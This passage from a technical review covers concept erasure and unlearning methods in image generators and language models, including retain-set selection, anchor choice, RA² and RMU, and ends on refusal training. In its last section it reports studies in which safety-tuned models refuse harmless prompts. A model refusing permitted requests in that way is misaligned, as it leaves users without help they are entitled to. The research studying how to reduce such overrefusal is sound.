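Here ε′ and ε are the noise predictions of the new and original models, *e* is the concept to erase, *n* is a neutral phrase such as "a photo", and R is the set of concepts to keep. The first term doesn't depend on *a*, so the inner search only has to find the retained concept whose output has changed most. The outer step then updates the weights to remove *e* and restore *a* at the same time.

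Checking every concept at every step would take far too long. Bui and colleagues therefore start from a list of the 3,000 most common English words and keep the 100 whose text embeddings are most similar to that of the erased concept. Training then repeats these steps 1,000 times:

1. Give each word in the pool a weight, and use the weights to pick a word in a way that still allows gradients to be computed.
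2. Adjust the weights twice, each time in the direction that increases the gap between the new and original outputs for the picked word.
3. Take the resulting word as *a*.
4. Update the model once on the combined loss.

An earlier attempt let the search move freely through the embedding space, starting from the erased concept. It quickly settled on prompts that produced only a background in the object's colours. Restricting the search to real words gave recognisable concepts.

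Like any loss that compares the new model with the original, the search can only react to damage that has already happened.

In the two-weight model, suppose the forget output must fall by 0.8. If the retain loss adds up the squared changes in the two retained outputs, the best update changes the neighbour by −0.47 and the distant example by +0.28. If the loss counts only the larger change, as this objective does, the best update changes each by 0.40. The largest change is smaller, but the average size of the changes rises slightly, from 0.38 to 0.40. A search that restores one example at a time approaches this balance by restoring the neighbour first, which disturbs the distant example until it becomes the worst case and the search switches to it.

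### Which concepts does erasure damage?

Bui and colleagues erased "nudity" and "garbage truck" separately from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator. Before and after each erasure, they generated 200 images for each of a range of other concepts and measured the change with CLIP, which rates how well an image matches a text. Erasing "garbage truck" mainly damaged "boat", "car" and "bus", while erasing "nudity" mainly damaged "naked", "women", "men" and "person". Neutral prompts such as "a photo" barely changed after either erasure, so using one as a retain example repairs little damage.

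Text similarity did not predict the damage well. Apart from "naked", the closest prompt to "nudity" in the embedding space was the empty prompt, yet its score fell least. This is a reason to measure damage instead of guessing it from similarity. It also shows a weakness in the search, which uses text similarity to choose the 100 words it considers.

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives another reason to measure which concepts erasure damages. Erasing "English Springer", a breed of spaniel, damaged closely related concepts, as expected, but also "bell cote" and "oboe". The original model had drawn those two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the others. In a later version of Stable Diffusion, the concepts unexpectedly damaged were "bell cote" and "projector". Someone choosing retain examples by how close their topic is to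 spaniels would miss "oboe", whereas a search could find it, but only if the pool of candidates included it.

### Searching compared with a fixed choice

When erasing "garbage truck", Bui and colleagues compared retaining the empty prompt, "lexus", "road", and the concept an adversarial search found at each step. Retaining "road" protected other concepts better than retaining the empty prompt, and using the search protected them best. When they erased "nudity", retaining "person" also worked much better than retaining a neutral prompt.

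The comparison did not include a randomly chosen concept. This matters because the search differs from the fixed choices both in picking heavily damaged concepts and in retaining many different concepts over the course of training. Drawing a new word at random for each step would provide the same variety with almost no computation.

A larger experiment compared the complete method with three others. ESD trains the model to steer away from the erased concept, UCE computes new weights with a formula, and Concept Ablation trains the model to generate something more general instead. Each method erased five of ten object classes at once, and an image classifier scored the results. The table gives averages over four different sets of five classes.

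| Method | Images of erased classes without the object | Images of other classes with the object |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.0% | 78.0% |
| ESD | 95.5% | 41.2% |
| UCE | 100% | 23.4% |
| Concept Ablation | 98.4% | 44.2% |
| Adversarial selection | 98.6% | 55.2% |

Adversarial selection preserved 11 points more than the next best method with equally good erasure, but it still lost almost 23 points compared with the original model. The results varied with the choice of classes, with a standard deviation of about 10 points for each of the two best methods. Because the methods differ in much more than their retain examples, we can't tell from the table how much the search contributed.

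Results for other targets were mixed. When the target was nudity, a detector found exposed body parts in 3.6% of images after adversarial selection and 5.3% after ESD, down from 16.7% before erasure. Adversarial selection also gave slightly better image quality than any of the other methods. When the target was an artist's style, adversarial selection erased it most strongly by CLIP score, but UCE changed other artists' work less.

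If finding the worst-damaged concept is what helps, a more thorough search should help more. Bui and colleagues tested this on the object classes:

| Change to the search | Erasure | Preservation |
|---|---|---|
| None (100 common words, two search steps) | 98.7% | 63.8% |
| Four search steps | 98.6% | 63.8% |
| Eight search steps | 98.8% | 54.1% |
| Pool of 50 words | 96.9% | 63.3% |
| Pool of 20 words | 96.8% | 63.3% |
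| Words from CLIP's own vocabulary | 97.9% | 69.2% |

Eight search steps lowered preservation by almost 10 points and did not improve erasure. A longer search may keep returning to a few extreme words and leave the rest unprotected, but the paper did not test this explanation. Changing the source of the candidate words added more than 5 points, so the list of candidates seems to matter at least as much as the number of search steps.

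The words the search finds can also be hard to interpret. While the model was being trained to forget "garbage truck", the search moved from "truck" to "title", then "morning", and finally "great". Bui and colleagues note that the images for these words changed smoothly from one step to the next, and suggest that the search follows visual content more than meaning. A developer would still find it hard to tell from such a list whether the training is protecting the right things.

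### Random retain prompts with a filter

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a search for the opposite purpose in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. At each step, their method, AdvUnlearn, looks for a prompt that makes the model draw the erased content again, then trains the model to resist that prompt. It draws the retain prompts at random.

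In their first version, the search made erasure more robust but harmed ordinary images. The share of attacks that recovered nudity fell from 73.2% with ESD to 43.5%, but the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a set of images differs from a reference set, rose from 18.2 to 26.5. Adding retain prompts lowered the FID to 19.9 but raised attack success to 64.8%. Training the part of the generator that processes the prompt, instead of the part that produces the image, lowered attack success to 21.1% and the FID to 19.3.

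The retain set consisted of 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object]", and each step used five of them, chosen at random. The object names came from either ImageNet or COCO, which are image collections. A language model such as GPT-4 removed prompts that might preserve the content being erased. For an object, it removed prompts that used the object's name or synonyms. For nudity, its instructions also covered prompts that could lead to nude images without mentioning nudity, such as those that emphasise attractive clothing.

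Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested the source and the filter separately, using sets of equal size:

| Source of object names | Filter | Successful attacks | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No | 51.4% | 19.09 |
| ImageNet | Yes | 45.1% | 19.10 |
| COCO | No | 38.0% | 18.85 |
| COCO | Yes | 21.1% | 19.34 |

Filtering the COCO prompts nearly halved the number of successful attacks, with only a small loss of image quality. The source of the prompts mattered even more, since attacks succeeded more than twice as often with filtered ImageNet prompts as with filtered COCO prompts. Even a retain set drawn from a list of everyday objects can therefore help preserve what the training is meant to remove.

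This is a bigger problem for adversarial selection than for random selection, because the prompts that removal damages most are often those closest to the removed content, which a filter should also catch. For "nudity", the pool that Bui and colleagues searched included "naked" and "sexual". If the search picks "naked", the retain loss trains the model to restore the images that the forget loss is removing. Their method still erased nudity better than the other three methods, but they did not test whether filtering the pool would have improved the result.

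Zhang, Chen and colleagues show that the random prompts also protected objects outside the retain set, such as toilets and cassette players, which the model could still draw. A filtered random set may be enough to preserve general image quality. However, their quality tests used ordinary captions and didn't measure damage to the concepts closest to the erased one, where adversarial selection should help most.

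### Measuring the damage once

A repeated search isn't the only way to find vulnerable concepts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, calculate the damage once, before the real edit. They first use a formula to find the change in weights, Δ, that would erase the target with no retain set at all. For each candidate concept with text embedding *c*, they then compute

shift = ‖Δ*c*‖²

and keep only the concepts whose shift is above the average. The final edit may change the weights only in directions that leave those concepts' outputs almost the same. Because every step is a formula, the whole method can erase 100 celebrities in five seconds.

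In the test that erased Van Gogh's style, filtering the retain set this way lowered the average FID for four other artists from 48.2 to 38.0, meaning their styles changed less. The FID for ordinary captions fell from 25.0 to 20.6, and erasure also improved slightly. This is the clearest numerical evidence for keeping the most affected examples, but the baseline was the full, larger retain set. In this method, every extra concept blocks more directions of change, so a smaller set could help regardless of which concepts it contained. A comparison with a random subset of the same size would have separated the effect of selection from the effect of size.

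A single measurement can also miss damage that the retain set itself causes. In the two-weight model, erasing the forget example without a retain set shifts the neighbour by 0.64 and leaves the distant example unchanged. The filter therefore keeps only the neighbour, but protecting it shifts the distant example by 1.33. A repeated search would detect this at a later step.

### Mined neighbours and a test against random ones

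Other recent methods look for neighbours without measuring damage. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) introduces NLCE, which searches a large pool such as the titles of Wikipedia articles. It takes the titles whose embeddings are closest to the target, discards abstract and rarely viewed ones, and uses CLIP to rank the rest by visual similarity. Without any training, it then suppresses the target in the generator's internal signals and strengthens the parts associated with the neighbours.

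The filters evidently let through some titles that only sound related. For the dog breed Bluetick, the ten neighbours included the Plott Hound and the Beagle, but also Huckleberry Hound, a cartoon character. For the flower Alpine Sea Holly, they included Flor de la Mar, a Portuguese ship, and Mount Sunflower, a hill in Kansas.

NLCE nevertheless performed well. After it erased the Bluetick breed, a classifier recognised 75.9% of images of other breeds and no images of Blueticks. With the best earlier method that also removed the target completely, the classifier recognised 73.3% of images of other breeds. When Shi and colleagues used NLCE to erase ten breeds at once, the classifier recognised 91.9% of images of the remaining breeds, but it also still recognised 26.8% of images of the erased ones.

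These results don't show that the mined neighbours are better than random ones, because the ablations vary the method's stages and the weight on the neighbours, not the choice of neighbours. With ten dog breeds or ten flowers, changing that weight from 0.8 to 1.2 made no difference to retained accuracy. This is probably because NLCE applies a concept's edit only when it detects that concept in the prompt, so most prompts about other breeds never trigger an edit.

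Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, did include a random choice of retained concepts. Their method, CARE, also works without training. It finds the direction in the generator's internal signals that represents the target, reduces the parts that direction shares with a few retained concepts, and removes what is left. They erased Bruce Lee with four kinds of retained concept and measured the damage to images of Tom Cruise.

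The best retain set excluded concepts close to the target. It gave a CLIP score of 17.2 for Bruce Lee, where lower means better erasure, and an FID of 6.5 for Tom Cruise, where lower means better preservation. Random concepts did worse on both measures, and unrelated concepts did particularly badly on preservation. Closely related concepts did worst, scoring 22.9 and 10.0. Selection therefore beat random choice here, but choosing the nearest concepts was worse than choosing at random.

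This seems to contradict the success of "road" and "person" in the experiments by Bui and colleagues. One difference is that CARE protects all its retained concepts together, whereas adversarial selection restores one at a time while the forget loss counteracts the restoration. Upman and colleagues explain that if the retained concepts are too close to the target, the protected features include those that make the target recognisable. That explains the weaker erasure but not the greater damage to the Tom Cruise concept. The comparison also covers only one celebrity and one random seed.

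Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with erasure in *RASteer*. When they fully protected the features that Snoopy shared with other characters, Snoopy remained recognisable. They therefore protect only a fraction 1 − *o* of the shared features, where *o* is the share of the target's direction that overlaps with the retained concepts. At an overlap of 0.2, the method protects 80% of the shared features, and at 0.8 it protects 20%. Adversarial selection does nearly the reverse, since it concentrates protection where the conflict is likely to be greatest.

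### What the search costs

An inner search adds computation to every training step. With their small pool and two search steps, Bui and colleagues needed less than an hour on one high-end graphics processor to erase most targets. Erasing nudity took up to six hours, even with the pool cut to 50 words, because it involved changing more of the network.

Longer searches can slow training considerably. In AdvUnlearn, each training step took 78.6 seconds with a 30-step search for attacks, or about 22 hours for the full 1,000 steps. A one-step search reduced this to 12.1 seconds per training step but raised the attack success rate from 21.1% to 28.9%. That search works on the forget side, so these figures are only a rough guide to how long training would take with a long search for retain examples.

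### Would it work for language models?

No published work seems to test worst-case retain selection in a language model. Related methods apply the worst case to something other than the choice of retain examples. *BalDRO* (2026) gives more weight to the examples that are hardest to forget. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) trains against an adversary that tries to restore the forgotten knowledge. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) uses an inner step to search for the small weight change that most increases the forget loss, and an outer step to lower the retain loss at the changed weights. This protects the retain set as a whole against a bad weight change, but doesn't choose which examples go in it.

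Tests of language models have the same imbalance. Peleg and colleagues judge forgetting by the worst case but retention by average accuracy. An average can hide a small group of questions that the model can no longer answer correctly, which are the questions adversarial selection should protect.

In the closest evidence from text, Chang and Lee found that syntactic neighbours usually lost the most performance and were also the best type to retain. This fits the idea of retaining the examples that training damages most. But they selected a whole type of question once, before training, and didn't compare it with a random retain set. In refusal training, the nearest equivalent to adversarial selection is to look for harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses, such as ones styled as attacks.

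The method could carry over. The retain loss could be the KL divergence between the new and original models' predictions on whichever question in a pool they differ on most. With 1,000 questions and 1,000 training steps, checking the whole pool at every step would take a million evaluations of the new model, while checking it every 50 steps would take 20,000. The original model's predictions need computing only once.

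Building the pool would be harder for a language model than for an image generator. A single word is enough to make an image generator draw a concept, but questions about a fact can be worded in many ways, so a list of common words would cover very little. A pool drawn from a mixed corpus may also contain unwanted material, like the 48 Harry Potter passages that GRACE missed. Successful unlearning changes the model's predictions on such passages more than on most others, so the search would tend to select them as retain examples.

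A developer could limit both this risk and the neglect of the average by checking the pool first, then choosing part of each batch by search and the rest at random. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on images or text.

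## What should the model do instead of the removed behaviour?

An image generator that has unlearned the English springer, a breed of spaniel, will still produce a picture when someone asks for a springer. The picture might show another spaniel, some other animal, an empty landscape or coloured noise. The developer chooses which of these to train the generator towards, called the anchor, and that choice also affects how much else the generator loses.

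Anchors are easy to confuse with retain examples because both can be ordinary harmless prompts, and the same concept can serve as both. For a retain example, training compares the new model's output with the original model's output for the same prompt, to keep the behaviour unchanged. For an anchor, training compares the new model's output for the removed prompt with the original model's output for the anchor prompt, to replace the removed behaviour. If "Clumber spaniel" is a retain example, the generator should keep drawing Clumber spaniels on request. If it is the anchor, the generator should draw a Clumber spaniel when asked for an English springer.

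The distance to the anchor matters because a larger change disturbs more of the model. In the two-weight model, lowering the forget output by 1 with no retain set lowered the neighbour's output by 0.8. If the anchor's output is 0.25 below the original forget output, the smallest update that reaches it lowers the neighbour's output by only 0.2. But the forget output has changed little, so the model may still show the behaviour the developer wanted to remove.

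Developers have used several kinds of destination:

| Destination | Example when removing "English springer" or a fact |
|---|---|
| Synonym | "springer spaniel" |
| Close sibling | "Clumber spaniel" |
| Broader category | "dog" |
| Unrelated concept | "church" |
| Empty prompt | whatever the generator draws without instructions |
| Random internal state | the random direction in RMU |
| Refusal sentence | "I don't know" |

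Gradient ascent and NPO have no anchor. They make the unwanted output less likely and leave its replacement to chance.

### How far the damage spreads

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* measured how erasing one concept affects others. Its test set, NetFive, has 25 concepts in five groups (dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment). Each group has one main concept and four that an image classifier tends to confuse with it. For example, the classifier's ten best guesses included "Clumber spaniel" for 315 of 500 generated images of English springers, but "Border collie" for only 39.

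The experimenters erased one concept at a time, using the empty prompt as the anchor, and generated 500 images of every concept. They measured damage to a concept as the drop in the percentage of its images for which the classifier's top five guesses included the right name. Erasing a concept mostly damaged its own group, apart from a few concepts elsewhere that the generator had drawn poorly from the start. Erasing concept A could also harm B more than erasing B harmed A. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh's style, guns or nudity did little damage to most of the 25 concepts.

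Counting the five best guesses is lenient, because a distorted spaniel may still pass. Stricter measures, such as counting only the single best guess, also showed weaker damage to more distant concepts. The severe damage was therefore local, which is a reason to look for retain examples nearby, but distant concepts aren't completely safe.

The experimenters then erased the main concept of each group with seven different anchors: a synonym, two siblings, a broader category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. The synonym did the least damage but also erased the least. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Siblings preserved other concepts best in all five groups, for example when "garbage truck" became "moving van" or "school bus".

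Sending "English springer" to the broader category "dog" still harmed related breeds, and erasure was slightly less complete with broader categories than with most other anchors. A broader category can still work well with a different method. *Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) always uses the broader category for objects, and sends "a painting by Van Gogh" to "a painting". It doesn't retrain the generator. At each step of generating an image, it compares the direction towards the erased concept with the direction towards the anchor, and makes a correction only if the image is heading clearly towards the erased concept. In a test with 12 kinds of object, a classifier recognised the erased object in 3.3% of images. It recognised other objects in 86.3%, compared with 88.3% before erasure. Because most other prompts trigger little or no correction, a poorly chosen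 anchor can do harm less often than in a method that changes the weights.

### Searching for the anchor during training

Picking a good sibling by hand is impractical for a long list of concepts, so *Fantastic Targets* introduces a method called Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE) that searches for one. Its objective resembles that of adversarial selection:

min over new weights, max over *t* in C: ‖ε′(*e*) − ε(*t*)‖² + λ × ‖ε′(*t*) − ε(*t*)‖²

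As before, ε′ and ε are the noise predictions of the new and original models, and *e* is the concept to erase. C is a list of candidate concepts. Here the same concept *t* is both the anchor and the retain example, whereas adversarial selection kept the anchor fixed and searched only for a retain example.

The search maximises both terms. The first is large when the original output for *t* differs from what the model now draws for *e*, which rules out synonyms. The second is large when training has disturbed *t*, which typically happens to close neighbours of *e*. The search should therefore find a concept close to *e* but not interchangeable with it.

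Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the concepts to erase and look up its current weights over 100 candidates, those with the most similar text embeddings.
2. Adjust these weights once, in the direction that increases the objective.
3. Blend the candidates according to the new weights, so that a few of them dominate, and use the blend as *t*.
4. Update the generator to reduce both terms.

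At the start of training the second term is still zero, so only the first guides the search, and it favours the candidates least like *e*. The anchor stays close to *e* at this stage only because the candidates come from the list of 100 similar concepts, so the source of that list matters a great deal.

When a generator had to forget five of ten object classes, AGE removed the object from 98.1% of images of the erased classes, compared with 98.6% for adversarial selection. It kept the object in 73.6% of images of the other classes, compared with 55.2% for adversarial selection. For nudity, AGE's anchors included "model", "drawing" and "toy". At the detector's middle setting, 1.5% of AGE's images showed exposed body parts, compared with 1.7% for adversarial selection, and AGE's general image quality was slightly better.

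The gain on objects comes partly from the choice of candidates, not only from the adaptive anchor. Adversarial selection drew its candidates from common English words, while AGE used the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the test classes. The paper compares four sources of candidates on the same set of erased classes. The erasure columns give the percentage of images in which the classifier did not find the erased object, and the preservation columns give the percentage in which it found the retained object.

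| Source of candidates | Erasure, best guess | Erasure, five best | Preservation, best guess | Preservation, five best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 97.1% | 93.5% | 80.8% | 94.4% |
| Common English words | 93.5% | 87.7% | 66.9% | 85.4% |
| CLIP's vocabulary | 93.4% | 85.0% | 70.0% | 87.6% |
| ChatGPT's list of similar objects | 83.6% | 41.8% | 80.9% | 96.5% |

AGE preserved far less with common words than with ImageNet classes. It preserved the most with ChatGPT's list, but often failed to erase the target. That list consisted of objects that resemble the target, and for "church" the search selected "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine". The generator still drew buildings that looked like churches. Maximising the first term was not enough to avoid near-synonyms when the list contained little else.

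The same trade-off appeared when the experimenters erased all 25 NetFive concepts at once and tested 75 others. With ImageNet classes, AGE kept 91.8% of the other concepts recognisable by the five-guess measure but erased only 65.6%. With common words, it kept 73.9% and erased 80.2%, only slightly better than ESD, which does not adapt its anchor (72.1% and 78.3%). The erasure may have been weak with ImageNet classes because a concept's best sibling can itself be due for erasure. If training maps "English springer" to "Clumber spaniel" and "Clumber spaniel" to "English springer", the generator can keep drawing both breeds under swapped names.

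### One sibling as the anchor, the rest in the retain set

A sibling used as the anchor can also bring the removed concept back. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) points out that a generator made to forget blood may still draw blood-like stains if the prompt mentions a wound. An anchor with strong associations of the same kind makes this more likely. The method therefore chooses one sibling as the anchor after two checks and puts others in the retain set.

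A language model first proposes siblings, meaning concepts in the same category that can't also be the target. An older language model, BERT, then fills in blanks such as "A key visual cue of a corgi is ___". For each candidate *a* and target *c*, SELECT computes

U(*a*, *c*) = average probability of *c*'s typical words when the sentence is about *a* / the same average when it is about *c*

and keeps only the candidates with the lowest ratios. It then substitutes each remaining candidate into ordinary prompts about the target and measures how natural the result sounds to a language model. The most natural candidate becomes the anchor, and the runners-up go into the retain set. For "corgi", the anchor is "dachshund", and the retain set contains the poodle, beagle, basset hound, chihuahua and pug. For "cat", the anchor is "dog", with the raccoon, lion, tiger, bear and wolf retained.

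SELECT and *Fantastic Targets* both recommend a sibling as the anchor, but they differ over what to do with the other siblings. AGE can blend several neighbours into one destination and move between them during training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues don't redirect the target to the siblings they retain, because they expect that doing so would let the concept re-emerge.

SELECT was tested as an addition to existing erasure methods, including SPEED. The table gives the percentage of images that a classifier recognised, averaged over nine objects erased one at a time.

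| Anchor | Erased object | Its synonyms | Nearby concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% | 94.6% |
| "Ground" | 35.6% | 44.1% | 91.6% | 94.6% |
| SELECT's sibling | 0.5% | 7.6% | 92.5% | 97.0% |

Nearly all the improvement is in erasure. After training to erase cats with the empty prompt as the anchor, the generator still produced recognisable cats in 85% of images, compared with none when the anchor was "dog". Preservation of nearby concepts improved by only about a point, even though SELECT retained sibling concepts and the other two versions retained random ones. Since the anchor and the retain set changed together, these results don't show how much each contributed.

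An experiment with celebrities does isolate the effect of the anchor. When erasing 100 people at once, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues couldn't retain each person's siblings, because some of those were also due for erasure, so they gave every version the same list of 100 other people to retain. With SPEED, replacing the anchor "a person" with SELECT's choices cut the share of images in which a detector recognised an erased celebrity from 24.2% to 12.7%, while recognition of retained celebrities fell only from 89.3% to 88.7%. The anchor mattered less with another method, MACE, where recognition fell from 2.5% to 1.6% for erased celebrities and by two points for retained ones.

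A very specific anchor can also harm general image quality. For nudity, SELECT's anchors were descriptions such as "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves". When SPEED used these anchors, a detector found 15 exposed body parts in images from a large set of risky prompts, compared with 75 when the anchor was "a person wearing clothes" and 265 when it was the empty prompt. But the FID for ordinary captions (lower is better) was 31.6 with SELECT's anchors, compared with 25.8 with "a person wearing clothes".

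How much the anchor matters also depends on the concept. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried seven kinds of anchor on about 300 concepts and measured how much of the generator's response to each concept remained after erasure. On average, 86% remained for artists' styles, 81% for objects and only 7% for celebrities. They then copied one layer at a time from an erased generator into the original. A few layers accounted for most of the erasure of a celebrity, while the erasure of styles and objects was spread over many. Within each category, concepts whose erasure was spread over more layers also tended to be harder to erase, but the correlations were only about 0.4. A developer therefore has more reason to compare anchors when removing an artist's style than when removing a celebrity.

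### Refusals and random states in language models

Substituting a sibling concept can be harmless in an image but make a text answer false. If a model must forget where someone was born, training it to name another city makes it give wrong information, while with a refusal the user at least knows that no answer is available. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists typical replies a model can give instead, such as "I'm drawing a blank on that one", along with polite refusals that refer to the question.

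The wording of the replacement may matter little. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), a method for removing facts from a few examples, compared three replacements: ending the text immediately, "I don't know." and "Hello." On one collection of facts, the main forgetting score (lower is better) was 0.4, 1.0 and 0.2, respectively, and the score for leaving other facts alone (higher is better) was 14.9, 16.4 and 14.9. These differences were all within the variation between runs, and two further collections gave similar results. But all three replacements are stock outputs unrelated to the question, so the comparison doesn't test a replacement related to it.

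Models can also favour a refusal without being trained on one. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the hazardous biology questions in WMDP. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, a model trained with RMU 62.5%, and one trained with NPO 94.2%. But the NPO model often produced gibberish when it had to write its own answers. It probably chose the fifth option because the other four had become so unlikely, so a multiple-choice test can make a broken model look like one that has learned to refuse.

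RMU does give the model's activations a target, but the target is a random direction that ordinary text is unlikely to produce. The later layers then receive input unlike anything they learned to process. This suppresses hazardous answers, but it can also suppress answers to harmless questions that mention the removed subject.

### RA²: sending forget text towards retain text

Ling and colleagues replace the random direction with hidden states that the model already produces for ordinary text. Their method, retain-anchored attraction (RA²), uses the retain set both to preserve behaviour and to supply the anchors. With the language model Zephyr, it works as follows:

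1. **Collect anchors.** Run Wikipedia text through the model and record the hidden state of each token at layer 7. Pick 5,000 of these states by repeatedly taking the one farthest from those already chosen, so that they cover the whole range.
2. **Keep them current.** For 100 warm-up steps and throughout training, move each anchor slightly towards the average of the new retain states assigned to it.
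3. **Assign destinations.** For each token of forget text, find the three anchors with the smallest cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Give anchor *j*, at distance *d*ⱼ, the weight αⱼ = exp(−*d*ⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(−*d*ᵢ/τ), where the sum runs over the three anchors and τ = 1.
4. **Attract.** Add up the three distances, each multiplied by its weight. The average over all forget tokens is the attraction loss, which takes the place of the forget loss.
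5. **Preserve.** On retain text, penalise the squared distance between the new and original hidden states at layer 8.
6. **Update.** Change selected weights in layers 5 to 8 to reduce 0.01 × attraction loss + 260 × retain loss, and repeat for 250 updates.

Suppose a token's three nearest anchors are at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Their weights are about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and the token contributes 0.37 × 0.1 + 0.33 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.3 ≈ 0.19 to the attraction loss. Training reduces this loss by turning the token's hidden state towards all three anchors, most strongly towards the nearest. This replaces the state that led to the hazardous answer with one close to what the later layers receive from ordinary prose.

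### Harmless questions close to the removed subject

The purpose of RA² is to protect what Ling and colleagues call forget-adjacent utility: the model's accuracy on harmless questions whose context brings in the removed subject. The added context must leave the question and its correct answer unchanged, and the answer must not reveal or help anyone infer the removed knowledge. They measure this in three ways:

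- They replace a wrong option in an MMLU question with a term from the removed domain. A question about scar tissue, for example, gets "SARS-CoV-2" as one of its options.
- They put a complete WMDP question and its answer before an MMLU question, and score only the MMLU answer.
- They label the same question either "general biology" or "biosecurity risk". In one case the question is about accounting.

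Models trained with RMU and RA² score almost the same on ordinary questions, with MMLU accuracy of 56.4% and 56.6% in the main comparison. When a WMDP question came before the MMLU question, accuracy fell to 29.4% after RMU, not far above guessing, and to 43.0% after RA². Over ten runs, the averages were 29.5% and 42.2%, compared with 55.9% for the original model, so RA² prevented about half of the loss. However, RA² also removed slightly less of the hazardous knowledge. Accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions was 29.2% after RA² and 26.6% after RMU.

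Both models were asked which pigment makes plants green, after a preface that mentioned a biosecurity review and said no operational instructions were needed. The RMU model wrote "This is a saaaa", while the RA² model still answered chlorophyll. RA² sometimes damaged the writing, though. When asked after a similar preface which blood cells carry oxygen, the RA² model correctly named red blood cells but added that they "containtain hemoglobin, a proteintein".

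On a second model, Qwen3 8B, the advantage was smaller. MMLU accuracy after a WMDP question was 44.5% with RMU and 50.6% with RA², down from 73.0%. Without the WMDP question, accuracy was 57.3% with RMU and 66.6% with RA², so adding the question caused a larger drop for RA² (16.0 points) than for RMU (12.8 points). A small drop can mean that a model is robust or that it was already doing badly without the added question, so the drop is only informative alongside the two accuracies.

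### Is the destination responsible?

To test whether it matters where forget states are moved, Ling and colleagues reversed the sign of the attraction loss, so that training pushed these states away from the retain anchors. Forgetting and ordinary MMLU accuracy stayed about the same, but accuracy after a WMDP question fell from 43.0% to 24.0%. Both versions used the same data, layers and retain loss, so this is good evidence that the direction of the push matters.

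A method can do well without an explicit anchor if it limits how far it pushes the model. Ling and colleagues added retain anchors and their retain loss to other methods. With gradient ascent, this raised accuracy after a WMDP question from 25.7% to 44.5%. But NPO already scored 45.3% without the additions, slightly more than RA² itself, with similar forgetting and an MMLU accuracy of 54.2%. The additions raised NPO's accuracy after a WMDP question to 49.1%.

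Another test replaced the three nearest anchors with a weighted average over all 5,000. Average accuracy on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions rose from 29.4% to 47.1%, compared with 53.9% for the original model, so most of the unwanted knowledge remained. Ling and colleagues take this as support for local destinations. But the average may also have pulled each token more weakly, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. Repeating the test with a larger weight on the attraction loss would help separate the two explanations.

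### Too near or too far

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared destinations at different distances, using the same erasure method and settings throughout. They erased ten concepts, including the corgi, Pikachu and the Eiffel Tower, and measured how much of its response the generator lost, both to the target and to other concepts.

| Anchor | Target removed | Damage to nearby concepts | Damage to a wider set |
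|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps with the target ("Welsh corgi") | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Looks similar ("shiba inu") | 10.1% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Broader category or empty prompt | 12.9% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Sibling ("poodle") | 15.5% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Unrelated ("banana") | 25.3% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

Sibling anchors removed more of the target than the broader category or the empty prompt, and did less damage. Unrelated anchors removed the most but did about twice as much damage as siblings. For each point of removal, damage to nearby concepts was 0.15 points with siblings, 0.18 with unrelated anchors and 0.33 with overlapping ones. The advantage of siblings over unrelated anchors is modest, and a fairer test would adjust the strength of training until every anchor removed the same amount. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. This experiment counts the dachshund as a lookalike of the corgi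 rather than a sibling, yet SELECT chose it as the corgi's anchor.

In RA², too high an attraction weight can undo the benefit of a nearby anchor. At two-thirds of the usual weight, accuracy on hazardous biology questions was still 59.5%, close to the original 63.7%. At the usual weight it was 31.9% in this set of runs, and MMLU accuracy after a WMDP question was 44.6%. Raising the weight by another third lowered hazardous biology accuracy to 29.5% and MMLU accuracy to 32.6%, so the model forgot only slightly more but lost most of its advantage over RMU. A developer therefore has to tune the anchor and the strength of training together, and check both the removed material and harmless prompts close to it. A test using only distant harmless prompts would not have revealed the problems with the near-synonyms in AGE or the random direction in RMU.

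## Why does refusal training cause overrefusal, and which harmless examples prevent it?

Refusal training teaches a model to give a reply that could follow any prompt. Training on harmful requests makes refusals more likely, but those requests alone don't teach the model when not to refuse. It can learn that only from the harmless examples in the retain set, and how well it learns depends on how closely those examples resemble the harmful requests.

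### How many refusals are too many?

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B, an early language model from Meta, on several mixtures of data. Each mixture combined 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, an open collection of instructions with answers, with between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, mostly refusals. The average harmfulness of the model's responses started to fall with only 100 harmful requests, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large reduction. The model did as well as before on tests of general ability.

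Bianchi and colleagues then tested the model on 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. After training with 2,000 harmful requests, the model was overly cautious in more than half of its replies to these prompts, though it still answered general instructions. The training mixture had ten harmless examples for every harmful one, so the cause can't simply be a shortage of harmless data. The researchers suspect the mixture contained too few examples like those in XSTest.

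They also found that a model trained on harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than a model trained on harmful instructions did. Refusal therefore depends partly on how a request is phrased. Similarly, in Chang and Lee's main experiment, unlearning did the most damage to questions of the same form as those being unlearned.

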